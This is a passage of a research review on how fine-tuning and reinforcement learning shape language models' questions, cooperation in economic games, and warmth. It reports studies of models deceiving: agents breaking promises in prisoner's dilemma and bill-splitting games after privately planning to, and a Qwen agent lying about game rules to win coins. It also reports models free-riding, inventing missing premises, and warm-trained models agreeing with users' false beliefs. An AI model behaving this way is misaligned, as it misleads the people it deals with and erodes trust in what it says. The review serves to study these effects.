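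The gap in acknowledgements is probably exaggerated. Shaikh and colleagues counted an acknowledgement only if it made up the whole message, so a message that expressed understanding and then gave advice did not count.

To find the cause, they trained Mistral 7B, an open model, with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. The table shows how often each act appeared in the emotional-support conversations.

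| Act | People | GPT-3.5 | Mistral after SFT | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Of the three acts, DPO made only follow-up questions rarer, and it raised acknowledgements above the human rate. It also reduced agreement with people about when to use each act. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, dropped from 0.27 to 0.19 for acknowledgements. Supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect on agreement.

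Llama models trained on human preferences showed a broader decline, with grounding acts falling by an average of 7% with PPO and 12% with DPO. The evidence that preference training makes models ask fewer questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it suppresses every grounding act.

Prompting GPT-3.5 made it ask more questions but did not correct their timing. When Shaikh and colleagues told it to ask clarifying and follow-up questions, follow-ups rose to 42% of its messages, 1.5 times the rate of the human supporters. It asked few clarifying questions, and their timing matched that of the human ones no better than chance.

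### Why single-turn judgements favour an answer

In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A judge who sees only a single reply has a reason to prefer answers, because a question becomes useful only after the user has replied, and the judge never sees that part.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give an example from programming. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One response supplies a complete function but also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user did not request. The other asks which method the user wants and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the complete function. Both responses score zero for correct code, because the function is wrong and the question contains no code. When the researchers simulated the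 next two or three turns and scored the result, the question scored clearly higher.

A shopping game by Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, makes the arithmetic explicit. A customer refers to an item, and the model must identify it. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and each question costs 0.1. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, answering now earns 2p − 1 on average. A question that settles the matter leads to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Asking is therefore worthwhile whenever

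$$2p-1 < 0.9, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < 0.95$$

With two equally likely jackets, guessing earns 0 and asking earns 0.9. If scoring stopped at the model's first message, guessing would still earn 0 but asking would earn −0.1, making it the worse choice.

### Grounding failures in real conversations

The 2023 experiment used a model to continue conversations between people. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied people's conversations with assistants, using logs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant.

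Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns, compared with 2% for the models. They also asked almost 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did. These ratios compare people in one role with models in another. The people who played assistants in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns, so the models' low rate alone does not show that they asked too little.

The users' corrections are stronger evidence. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the models but only 3% of their turns with a human assistant, though differences in the collections' tasks may explain part of the gap. Problems also tended to persist. In WildChat, the chance that users would repair or rephrase something in a given turn was 12% at the outset and rose to 30% if they had done so in their previous turn.

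The models often covered several possible meanings at once instead of asking. They gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. They also acknowledged too much, for example by saying they could help with the task and then misunderstanding it. Such phrases sound attentive but are poor evidence that the model has understood. This excess of acknowledgements differs from the 2023 result for GPT-3.5, partly because the later study counted acknowledgements within longer messages.

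Agents that operate a computer for a user still seldom ask clarifying questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involve finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Only 24% of all the agents' questions were about something the user had omitted, and more than half were about a requirement the user had already stated.

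### Rewarding what the question leads to

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, developed an early way to judge questions by their results. They gave a small model everyday requests from simulated users, such as a request for a pasta recipe, without describing the users' tastes. GPT-4, which was given those tastes, wrote an ideal answer to each request. The small model held ten short conversations for each user and request. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable and trained the model to imitate its questions.

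After two rounds of training, a judge preferred the trained model's final answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. Training on questions alone damaged the model's ability to answer, and the researchers warn that such a model may end up only asking questions. They prevented this damage by also training the model on its own answers from the previous round.

Wu and colleagues' CollabLLM, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, extends the idea to whole conversations. For each possible response, another model simulates the user for a few more turns. The reward is the quality of the eventual result, minus a penalty for length, plus a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was.

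On a separate test of ambiguous questions, the model asked for clarification 53% of the time, up from 16%. However, it also did so for 28% of the clear questions, up from 10%. The odds of asking rose almost sixfold for ambiguous questions and more than threefold for clear ones. Much of the change was therefore a general increase in asking. The interactivity rating may have encouraged this, since it rewards engagement whether or not a question is needed.

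In a writing study with 201 participants, people were still 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the original model, and they spent 10.4% less time on the work. A version that the researchers only prompted to be proactive was slower than CollabLLM, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, took the user's effort into account in the reward. Their 36-billion-parameter agent worked on coding and research tasks from deliberately vague requests and could ask a simulated user questions. In addition to the reward for task success, it received a bonus of 0.05 if every question was easy to answer. It lost 0.1 for each question the user could not answer and 0.5 for each one that would require extra work from the user.

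On a coding task that involved finding the functions to change, the trained agent asked at least one question about every vague request, up from half, but seldom asked about precise ones. The number of questions that the user could not answer rose early in training and then fell.

Better training can also lead a model to ask fewer questions, so a falling count does not always mean that the model has become less careful. *Asking What Matters* (2026) rewards questions that are relevant to a software task and that the user can probably answer. Its 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards the model for what each exchange reveals about the user's goal, which reduced requests for clarification from 4.2 to 1.3 per task.

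### When only task success earns reward

Sun and colleagues also trained their agent on task success alone. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing what a neutral reward does. The coding score rose from 38.6 to 56.8, about the same as with the full reward. The proactivity score (the share of sessions that placed little burden on the user) hardly changed, going from 43.7 to 42.5 on coding and from 37.6 to 39.6 on research.

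Sun and colleagues conclude that purely task-oriented training harms interaction, but these figures do not show that it reduced questions. Another version of the agent, which lacked only the reward for sparing the user effort, learned to hand some of its own work to the user by asking a growing number of questions that users could not easily answer.

The loss is clearer in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's game. Before training, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model asked questions in 52% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 74% of the ambiguous cases. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart. The researchers first trained it to imitate an ideal questioner, and it then asked the right number of questions 98% of the time. They continued training with GRPO, using the reward described above.

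In one of five GRPO runs, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed more, which lowered its reward. If two candidates remain after the first question, guessing gives a total reward of −0.1 on average, while asking a second question that identifies the right candidate gives 0.8.

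The reward favoured the second question, so the problem was probably how the training assigned credit. GRPO gave each whole conversation one score and compared only four attempts at a time, and cases that needed several questions made up about 9% of the training data. Khebour and Krishnaswamy also used the same reward to train a small separate component that decided only whether to ask or answer, and it kept asking in all five runs. Training can therefore remove a useful habit when the signal is too noisy to reinforce it.

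In mathematics training, a model usually has nothing to gain by asking for missing information. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning on final answers uses fully specified problems, though real users often omit something essential.

*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) tested reasoning models on incomplete problems. The models asked for the missing information about 25% of the time, and about 50% when the prompt told them to ask if necessary. They asked less often on harder problems, and tended to produce a solution even after recognising that the problem was incomplete. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) reports that inventing missing premises appears more pronounced in models trained with reinforcement learning.

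The remedy is again to reward the useful response. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for answering complete problems correctly, and for declining unanswerable ones and correctly naming what was missing. The model improved at both declining and naming the missing information, while largely keeping its performance on ordinary problems.

### Questions a model asks itself

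Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, found questions increasing without any reward for them. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a pretrained model with no assistant training, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. The reward was

$$R = 0.9\times\text{accuracy}+0.1\times\text{correct format}$$

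where each part is 0 or 1. The format part checked only that the reasoning and the answer were in the right places.

Over 250 steps of PPO, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Every ten steps, the researchers gave the model 1,024 new problems and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four conversational behaviours in the model's private reasoning. Questions followed by their answers increased throughout training, as did conflicts of perspective, such as "Wait, that can't be right". Shifts to a new approach increased until about step 160, then declined as fewer were needed. Reconciliation, in which the reasoning combines conflicting views, hardly increased.

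By step 120, the reasoning sometimes read like a conversation between two people working together, with remarks such as "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers". Nobody had shown the model any dialogues for this task, although its pretraining data must have contained many conversations.

A priming experiment tested whether the conversational form helped learning. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on 500 correct solutions before reinforcement learning. One set of solutions was written as discussions between two to four characters, and the other, for the same problems, as monologues.

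| Model and training step | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

The dialogues clearly sped up learning, but it is less certain that they raise final accuracy. The paper reports a higher final accuracy for Llama in one place and reports in another that both versions eventually converge. The unprimed Qwen model also caught up.

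In a different model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers also strengthened an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" Accuracy on Countdown rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours became more common. But the model also checked results and backtracked more often, which could improve its arithmetic however it words those steps.

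The evidence on agreeable turns is weaker because Kim and colleagues did not track them during the Countdown training and only compared finished models. After adjustment for length, the share of reasoning texts with agreement, solidarity or relief of tension was 28 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning training. The share with disagreement, antagonism or tension was 16 points higher. For QwQ-32B, compared with its assistant counterpart, the supportive share was 31 points higher and the antagonistic share 45 points higher. The models in each pair differ in more than their reward, so these comparisons do not show that rewarding accuracy made supportive turns more common.

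### Conversational form without courtesy

The two findings are consistent if training makes a conversational habit more common where it improves the score. When the model asks itself a question in private reasoning, it answers the question before anyone scores the result, but a single-turn judge scores a question to the user before the user can reply.

Several results support this explanation. In CollabLLM, simulating later turns made the programming question the better response. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), a larger penalty for clarifying questions made a model ask fewer of them. The model in the Countdown training changed approach less often late in training, which also fits, since each change takes effort and the model was finding answers sooner. The GRPO run that dropped its second question is an exception, and it shows that a real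 benefit is not enough if the training algorithm can't detect it.

Self-questioning also seems to stay in private reasoning, where it was useful. Reasoning models question themselves frequently, yet they asked the user about only a quarter of the incomplete mathematics problems. If the habit reflected a general wish to understand the other person, we would expect the models to ask users more questions.

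Much of what Kim and colleagues count as conversation is a way of searching for an answer. Their definition of question-answering includes trying something and reporting the result, which is ordinary trial and error. Their definition of conflict includes "No, actually...", a correction that most people would soften for a colleague. Private reasoning has no listener to offend, so an increase in blunt self-correction is weak evidence of how the model will treat a user. An increase in agreement is weak evidence too, since "Yes, that makes sense" may only mark a step that passed a check.

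Sun and colleagues' agent is better evidence of how task reward affects consideration for another party, because its simulated users had preferences about how it should deal with them. For example, some wanted no questions, or wanted them only at the beginning. Training on task success alone made the agent better at the users' tasks but lowered its score for following these preferences from 69.1 to 57.4 on coding and from 64.8 to 48.2 on research. The surface-style reading predicts this result when consideration earns no reward and may interfere with the task. With a reward for following the preferences, the scores rose to 89.3 on coding and 76.9 on research.

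## Cooperation after training on payoffs

Training on task success alone made Sun and colleagues' agent less considerate in the tasks it was practising. If courtesy reflects a cooperative disposition, an agent that learns to be greedy in one setting should also share less in others. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, looked for this effect using economic games. Greed is easier to recognize in these games than in bargaining because the player represents nobody else, whereas a buyer that stops conceding may only be serving its user.

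### From one game to other tests

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In a common version, both earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the repeated game, they play many rounds, so each can retaliate if the other defects.

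Jiao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to maximize its own payoff in the repeated game against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. This result is expected if the opponent always cooperates, because defecting for ten rounds earns 50 points and cooperating earns 30. Against an opponent that copied the model's previous move, constant defection would earn only 14.

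The researchers then gave the model three tests that were not part of its training. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. Tests of social value orientation measure how much weight people give to someone else's gain by having them choose between ways of dividing money, such as $85 each or $100 for themselves and $50 for the other person. The Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire asks people how much they agree with statements about their own superiority and about other people as rivals. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the model before training.

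This is the most direct evidence that payoff training can affect conduct more widely, but the paper's abstract reports only the direction of the change. It doesn't identify the model or report whether the model gave away slightly less or nothing at all. It mentions only a comparison with the untrained model, which can't show that the selfish payoff caused the change. To show that, the researchers would need to compare the model with a copy trained for equally long on something neutral, such as arithmetic, or against an opponent that punished defection.

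The Dictator Game and the orientation test also resemble the training game, since in each the model divides points or money between itself and someone else. A habit of taking the larger number would carry over without any deeper change in the model. The questionnaire results are harder to explain this way because there is nothing to divide, although a model's self-description is weak evidence of how it would treat anyone. Good conduct can also generalize beyond training, as OpenAI found with reinforcement learning on beneficial traits.

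Models from different families learn to defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used GRPO to train several open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on the prisoner's dilemma. Each model played against itself and was rewarded with its own payoff. The researchers called the moves A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognize the game. All the models began with average rewards above the 1 point per round that mutual defection yields, then drifted down towards it. This game had no KL penalty, but the models also ended up playing greedily in two games about dividing goods, which had a weak one.

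### Reasoning models that share less

Developers train reasoning models partly on checkable answers, so studying these models might reveal whether rewarding correctness has a similar effect. Li and Shirado (2025) compared five pairs of models in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. Each pair had one model with extended reasoning and one without, and each model played each game 100 times.

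In the Dictator Game, the model had 100 points to share. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive double. In the Public Goods Game, four players each chose whether to put 100 points into a common pool, which the game doubled and split equally. A player who contributed got back only 50 points from that contribution, but each of the other three also gained 50.

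| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Share given in Dictator Game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in Public Goods Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |
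| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 50% → 10% | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% |

Cooperation fell in every comparison, though by very different amounts. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a longer public-goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

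The four models without extended reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none ever gave 5 or fewer, which the researchers classed as free riding. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 tokens and was a free rider 69% of the time, while o1-preview contributed an average of 9.2 and was a free rider 51% of the time.

More reasoning sometimes increased giving, however. Piedrahita and colleagues ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The share of free riders fell from 7% at low to zero at medium, then rose to 30% at high, so the agents differed more in how much they gave at the high setting.

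### Why these pairs do not isolate reinforcement learning

OpenAI released o1 months after GPT-4o, and the two models may differ in their data, preference training and safety training as well as in reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Li and Shirado assume that the models in each pair share most of their foundations and differ mainly in reasoning. Even if that is right, a reasoning model differs from its partner both in its training and in writing out its reasoning before it answers.

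The Claude and Qwen pairs each compare a single model with thinking switched on and off. Any reinforcement learning the model has had is present in both conditions, so these pairs test the effect of deliberation rather than of that training. Turning thinking on barely changed cooperation in Claude but eliminated it in Qwen.

Prompting a model to deliberate can also reduce cooperation without any new training. When Li and Shirado prompted GPT-4o to reason in 15 steps before playing the Public Goods Game, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and then answer again cut the rate by more than half. Much of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 could therefore come from o1 reasoning before it plays, and none of these comparisons shows how much correctness rewards contributed. Researchers could find out by adding these games to the mathematics-only experiment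 suggested for the cake scenes.

### Newer models

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reported a less gloomy comparison. Three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) and three newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. A "generous" partner always returned cooperation and often forgave defection. An "extortionist" partner cooperated just enough to keep the other player interested. Before the game, the researchers told the models whether their partner had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none.

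The newer models cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds overall, which was no lower than before. Claude's rate was 57% in both generations, while OpenAI's rose from 43% to 54%. The newer models cooperated far more with generous partners (91%) than with extortionist ones (18%). Cooperation also varied with reputation, from 62% when it was good to 42% when it was bad.

De Melo and colleagues also had the models play a harmony game, in which cooperating is the best choice for each player whatever the other does. The newer models cooperated 100% of the time. The older ones did so only about 60% of the time, often because they were trying to match a partner's move. A selfish player who understood the game would cooperate in every round, so the newer models' result shows better understanding but isn't evidence of good will. The older models' lower rate means that their choices in the prisoner's dilemma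 may also partly reflect confusion about the payoffs.

The final round is more revealing because the partner can no longer retaliate. In this version, defecting against a cooperating partner earned 7 points and cooperating earned 5. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round, and Claude 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise cooperated more often when the partner's facial expressions seemed cooperative. Claude's choice is consistent with a cooperative disposition, but a strong habit of returning cooperation would also produce it.

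The partner's facial expressions are the closest thing to courtesy in this experiment. After each round, the model saw a picture of its partner looking, for example, pleased at mutual cooperation or sorry to have missed a chance to exploit the model. Among the older models and a comparison group of people, cooperation averaged 55% with cooperative expressions and 44% with competitive ones. The expressions had no overall effect on the newer models. If newer models respond to friendly words in the same way, courtesy may benefit an agent less with them than with older models, at least once they can see how the agent behaves.

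This comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. De Melo and colleagues warn that the generations also differ in size, data, preference training and safety tuning. The newer models had to explain every decision, while the older ones did so only in separate runs. Even with reduced thinking, the newer models did better than the older ones in the harmony game, which suggests that part of the improvement came from training.

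### Selfish, or following a goal

A model that defects may care only about itself, or it may have decided that the task is to score points. Neither of the 2025 comparisons gave the models a goal. In the games with a single decision, Li and Shirado gave the rules and said that everything else, including "preferable strategies", was uncertain. Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any goal. The reasoning models may still have supplied their own. In one of Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o's five steps of reasoning ended with uncertainty and "maximizing self-interest", a goal it had not been given.

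The textbook solution to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect. A model that has practiced many problems with one right answer may defect because it treats the game as another such problem, and it could still cooperate in other settings.

But the reasoning models pursued their self-interest shortsightedly and did not score especially well when play was repeated. Li and Shirado had groups of four play the Public Goods Game for ten rounds, in which full cooperation would have earned a group 4,000 points. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932, and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 tended to earn more than its partners at first by free riding on their contributions, but GPT-4o then contributed less. In Piedrahita and colleagues' game, each agent would have earned 40 tokens per round if all had free ridden and 52 if all had cooperated fully. GPT-4o averaged 48.1 and o1-mini 39.8.

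Self-interest can't explain every failure to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative? (2026)* concerns models that fail to collaborate even when helping doesn't disadvantage them. It also cites evidence that models manage shared resources better when they are prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Because a short instruction can improve their behavior, these models don't seem firmly selfish.

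Piche and colleagues' experiments show how much a model's conduct depends on what its training rewards. They first trained a model with Advantage Alignment, a method that adds a term to the usual update. The term favours moves that also benefit the other player when the agent has been doing well lately, and moves that hurt the other player when it has been doing badly. In most runs, this produced an agent that cooperated with cooperators and punished defectors.

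The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new model against it with ordinary GRPO, rewarding the model only for its own payoff. The new model learned to cooperate. Payoff training had made other models greedy, but against this agent cooperation earned more. Jiao and colleagues' result may therefore depend heavily on their cooperative opponent, and a model trained against an opponent that retaliates might not become more selfish in the Dictator Game.

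### Promises of cooperation, then defection

Most of these experiments could not have detected a change in courtesy, because an experimenter has to let the players talk to see whether friendly words and selfish choices go together. The players in Li and Shirado's games exchanged no messages, Piedrahita and colleagues allowed no communication, and de Melo and colleagues' models sent only their moves. Jiao and colleagues' tests consist of choices and questionnaire answers.

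In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) trained the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on payoffs. Two agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and sent each other a message after each decision. Prompts gave each agent a hidden character, which was neutral, benevolent or deceptive. The game also reversed 10% of moves at random, so an agent that defected could plausibly call it an accident.

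The deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, while neutral agents broke 1.1% and benevolent agents broke none. The neutral agents' messages were friendly and honest. One agent said it would defect in the current round but added, "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward". The deceptive agents also sent reassuring messages, but these carried almost no information about the agents' next moves.

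The wording of a deceptive agent's promise gave partners little indication of whether the agent meant to keep it. A classifier that read only the message text scored 0.65 at separating promises the agent meant to keep from those it meant to break, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that read the model's internal activity scored 1.00. Both scores rest on only 25 promises that the agent meant to keep, out of 1,261 in total.

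A prompt told these agents to deceive, so the experiment shows that a model can combine warm promises with defection, but not that it would learn to do so. The payoffs suggest that training on them would favour friendly lies in a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource and discourage them in the two-player game. In the two-player game, partners retaliated, and a deceptive agent earned 1.69 points per round against a neutral one, less than the 2.33 that a neutral agent earned against another neutral one. In the shared-resource game, the other players could not exclude a cheat, and a deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 points per round when the players could talk and 3.76 when they could not.

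Models also break promises without being told to deceive. In *When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), five copies of a model played games over ten rounds, making private plans, announcing their moves and then acting. In one game, diners split the bill equally, so anyone who orders an expensive meal makes the others pay for most of that meal. GPT-5.2 broke its announcement 96.7% of the time, usually by announcing a cheap meal and ordering an expensive one, and it had nearly always planned in private to do so.

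Llama 4 Maverick broke its word even more often in the same game, at 98.4%, but in the opposite direction, announcing expensive meals and ordering cheap ones. This left everyone better off, so breaking a promise is not always selfish. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the diners' game but only 6% in the second. Across all six games, the share of announcements it broke ranged from zero to 61.9%, so the game mattered at least as much as the model.

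Models may break promises without recognizing it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned promises to nine models instead of letting them choose their own. The models broke these promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average, and most of the models usually did so without acknowledging it in their reasoning.

A model can also be uncooperative and honest about it. According to *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker (2026)*, Grok cooperated 16% of the time in a game where agents contribute tokens, but deceived others 0.9% of the time. Qwen contributed nothing when agents could not communicate. When they could, Qwen made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them.

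### Messages and choices under payoff training

Piche and colleagues' third game, Trust-and-Split, comes closest to showing how training on payoffs affects words and choices together. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each receives a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends the other a message in its own words, and then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims.

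The players get the best joint result when they reveal their hands honestly and give all ten coins to the winner, for an average of 50 points per player. If both always claim all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the other player, an average of 27.5.

In this game, agents trained on their own payoff told each other their hands honestly but then claimed all the coins. They had little reason to lie, because their partner would claim every coin whatever they said. Qwen2.5-7B agents trained this way averaged 27.5, compared with 49.9 when Piche and colleagues rewarded each agent with the two players' combined payoff. Honest messages could therefore accompany either greedy or cooperative choices, depending on the reward.

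Lying became useful when the partner took messages into account. Piche and colleagues trained another Qwen agent against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to reason only briefly. The Qwen agent sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and its partner accepted the smaller share. The researchers give examples of these lies but don't report how often they occurred. Even so, the contrast fits the surface-style reading, in which training changes a feature of the messages when doing so increases reward.

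Piche and colleagues did not measure courtesy, so it is unknown whether the greedy agents stayed polite while claiming every coin. Hua and colleagues measured both courtesy and concessions, but only in bargaining. No experiment appears to have trained a model on its own payoff and then measured both how politely it promises to cooperate and whether it keeps its word. Trust-and-Split would suit such an experiment well, because researchers can train the same model on either its own payoff or the combined one. They could count the courteous phrases in both versions' messages and then have both play the Dictator Game, where giving earns no reward.

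## Warmth and other traits trained directly: side effects and survival

Training a model on its own payoff can make it more selfish in other tests. Other researchers have trained traits such as warmth and compassion directly, then checked what else changed or whether the trait survived further training. If courtesy is only a style, a developer should be able to add or remove it without changing what the model tells people or does for them. Survival is a weaker test of whether courtesy is more than a style, because even a punctuation habit can last if later training doesn't discourage it.

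### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known argument that assistant training changes only style is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* (2023) introduced. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, meaning later training as an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, the model has already learned many ways of writing, and the later training picks one. If that is right, a few examples should be enough, so *LIMA* collected only 1,000 prompts and responses. The prompts were varied, but the responses were all in the consistent style of a helpful assistant.

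These examples did produce a strong instruction-following model, according to Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They describe two further arguments for the hypothesis: fine-tuning can work while training less than 1% as many parameters as the model contains, and a careful prompt sometimes works without any training. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, which would be odd if the model already had the capability.

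Vergara-Browne and colleagues blame part of this dispute on vague terms such as "knowledge" and "formats". They propose measuring how much information someone has to add to a model to make it good at a task:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \;=\; \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ on task T when it can use the model's weights θ. The program may contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt, so the measure puts all three arguments on one scale. Nobody can compute the shortest length, but any program that scores at least δ sets an upper limit. On some of their tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. With a model that had only been pretrained, the best performance could take megabytes or gigabytes.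 Post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude, so it made existing abilities far easier to reach.

Assistant training can add little information and still change more than style. The rule "lie whenever it helps you" is very short, but a model that followed it would behave quite differently. So the amount of information that training adds doesn't show whether courtesy is superficial. A better test is to change a model's manner and see whether the content of its answers changes too.

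### Training five models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran this test in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's writing leads users to infer good intentions. This is broader than courtesy because it includes empathy, informal language, words like "we", and validation of the user's feelings.

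The researchers took 3,667 replies from people's conversations with ChatGPT. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style while preserving its exact meaning and factual accuracy, and they checked a sample of 50 messages. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five assistant models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the warm replies.

The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* used an automatic score and human ratings to confirm that the models had become warmer. The score compares how likely a text is after "The friend said" and after "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared the original models with the versions trained for two passes.

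The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of test questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task.

The researchers also added a personal remark, a false belief, or both to each question. The table shows how much more often the warm models were wrong than the originals.

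| What the user wrote | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user who was feeling down thought the Earth was flat. The original model replied that it is a sphere, while the warm model sympathized and agreed with the user. Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely than the original models to affirm a false belief. The paper's abstract reports an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is above most of these averages and may describe the models and conditions with the largest effects.

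### Ruling out other causes

General damage from fine-tuning does not seem to explain the result. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only these tests would probably have missed the problem.

Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained more errors. Adjusting for length lowered the estimated effect of warmth only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

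The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Cold models made fewer errors than warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. Changing the style therefore did not reduce accuracy by itself, although the comparison is less exact for GPT-4o, whose cold version became unstable and needed a lower learning rate. Prompting the original models to be warm had an effect similar to that of warmth training, but smaller and less consistent.

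### Why warmth might bring mistakes

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, so warm wording and accommodation occur together in human text. A model that learns more of one may also learn more of the other. This explanation fits the results for sadness and false beliefs.

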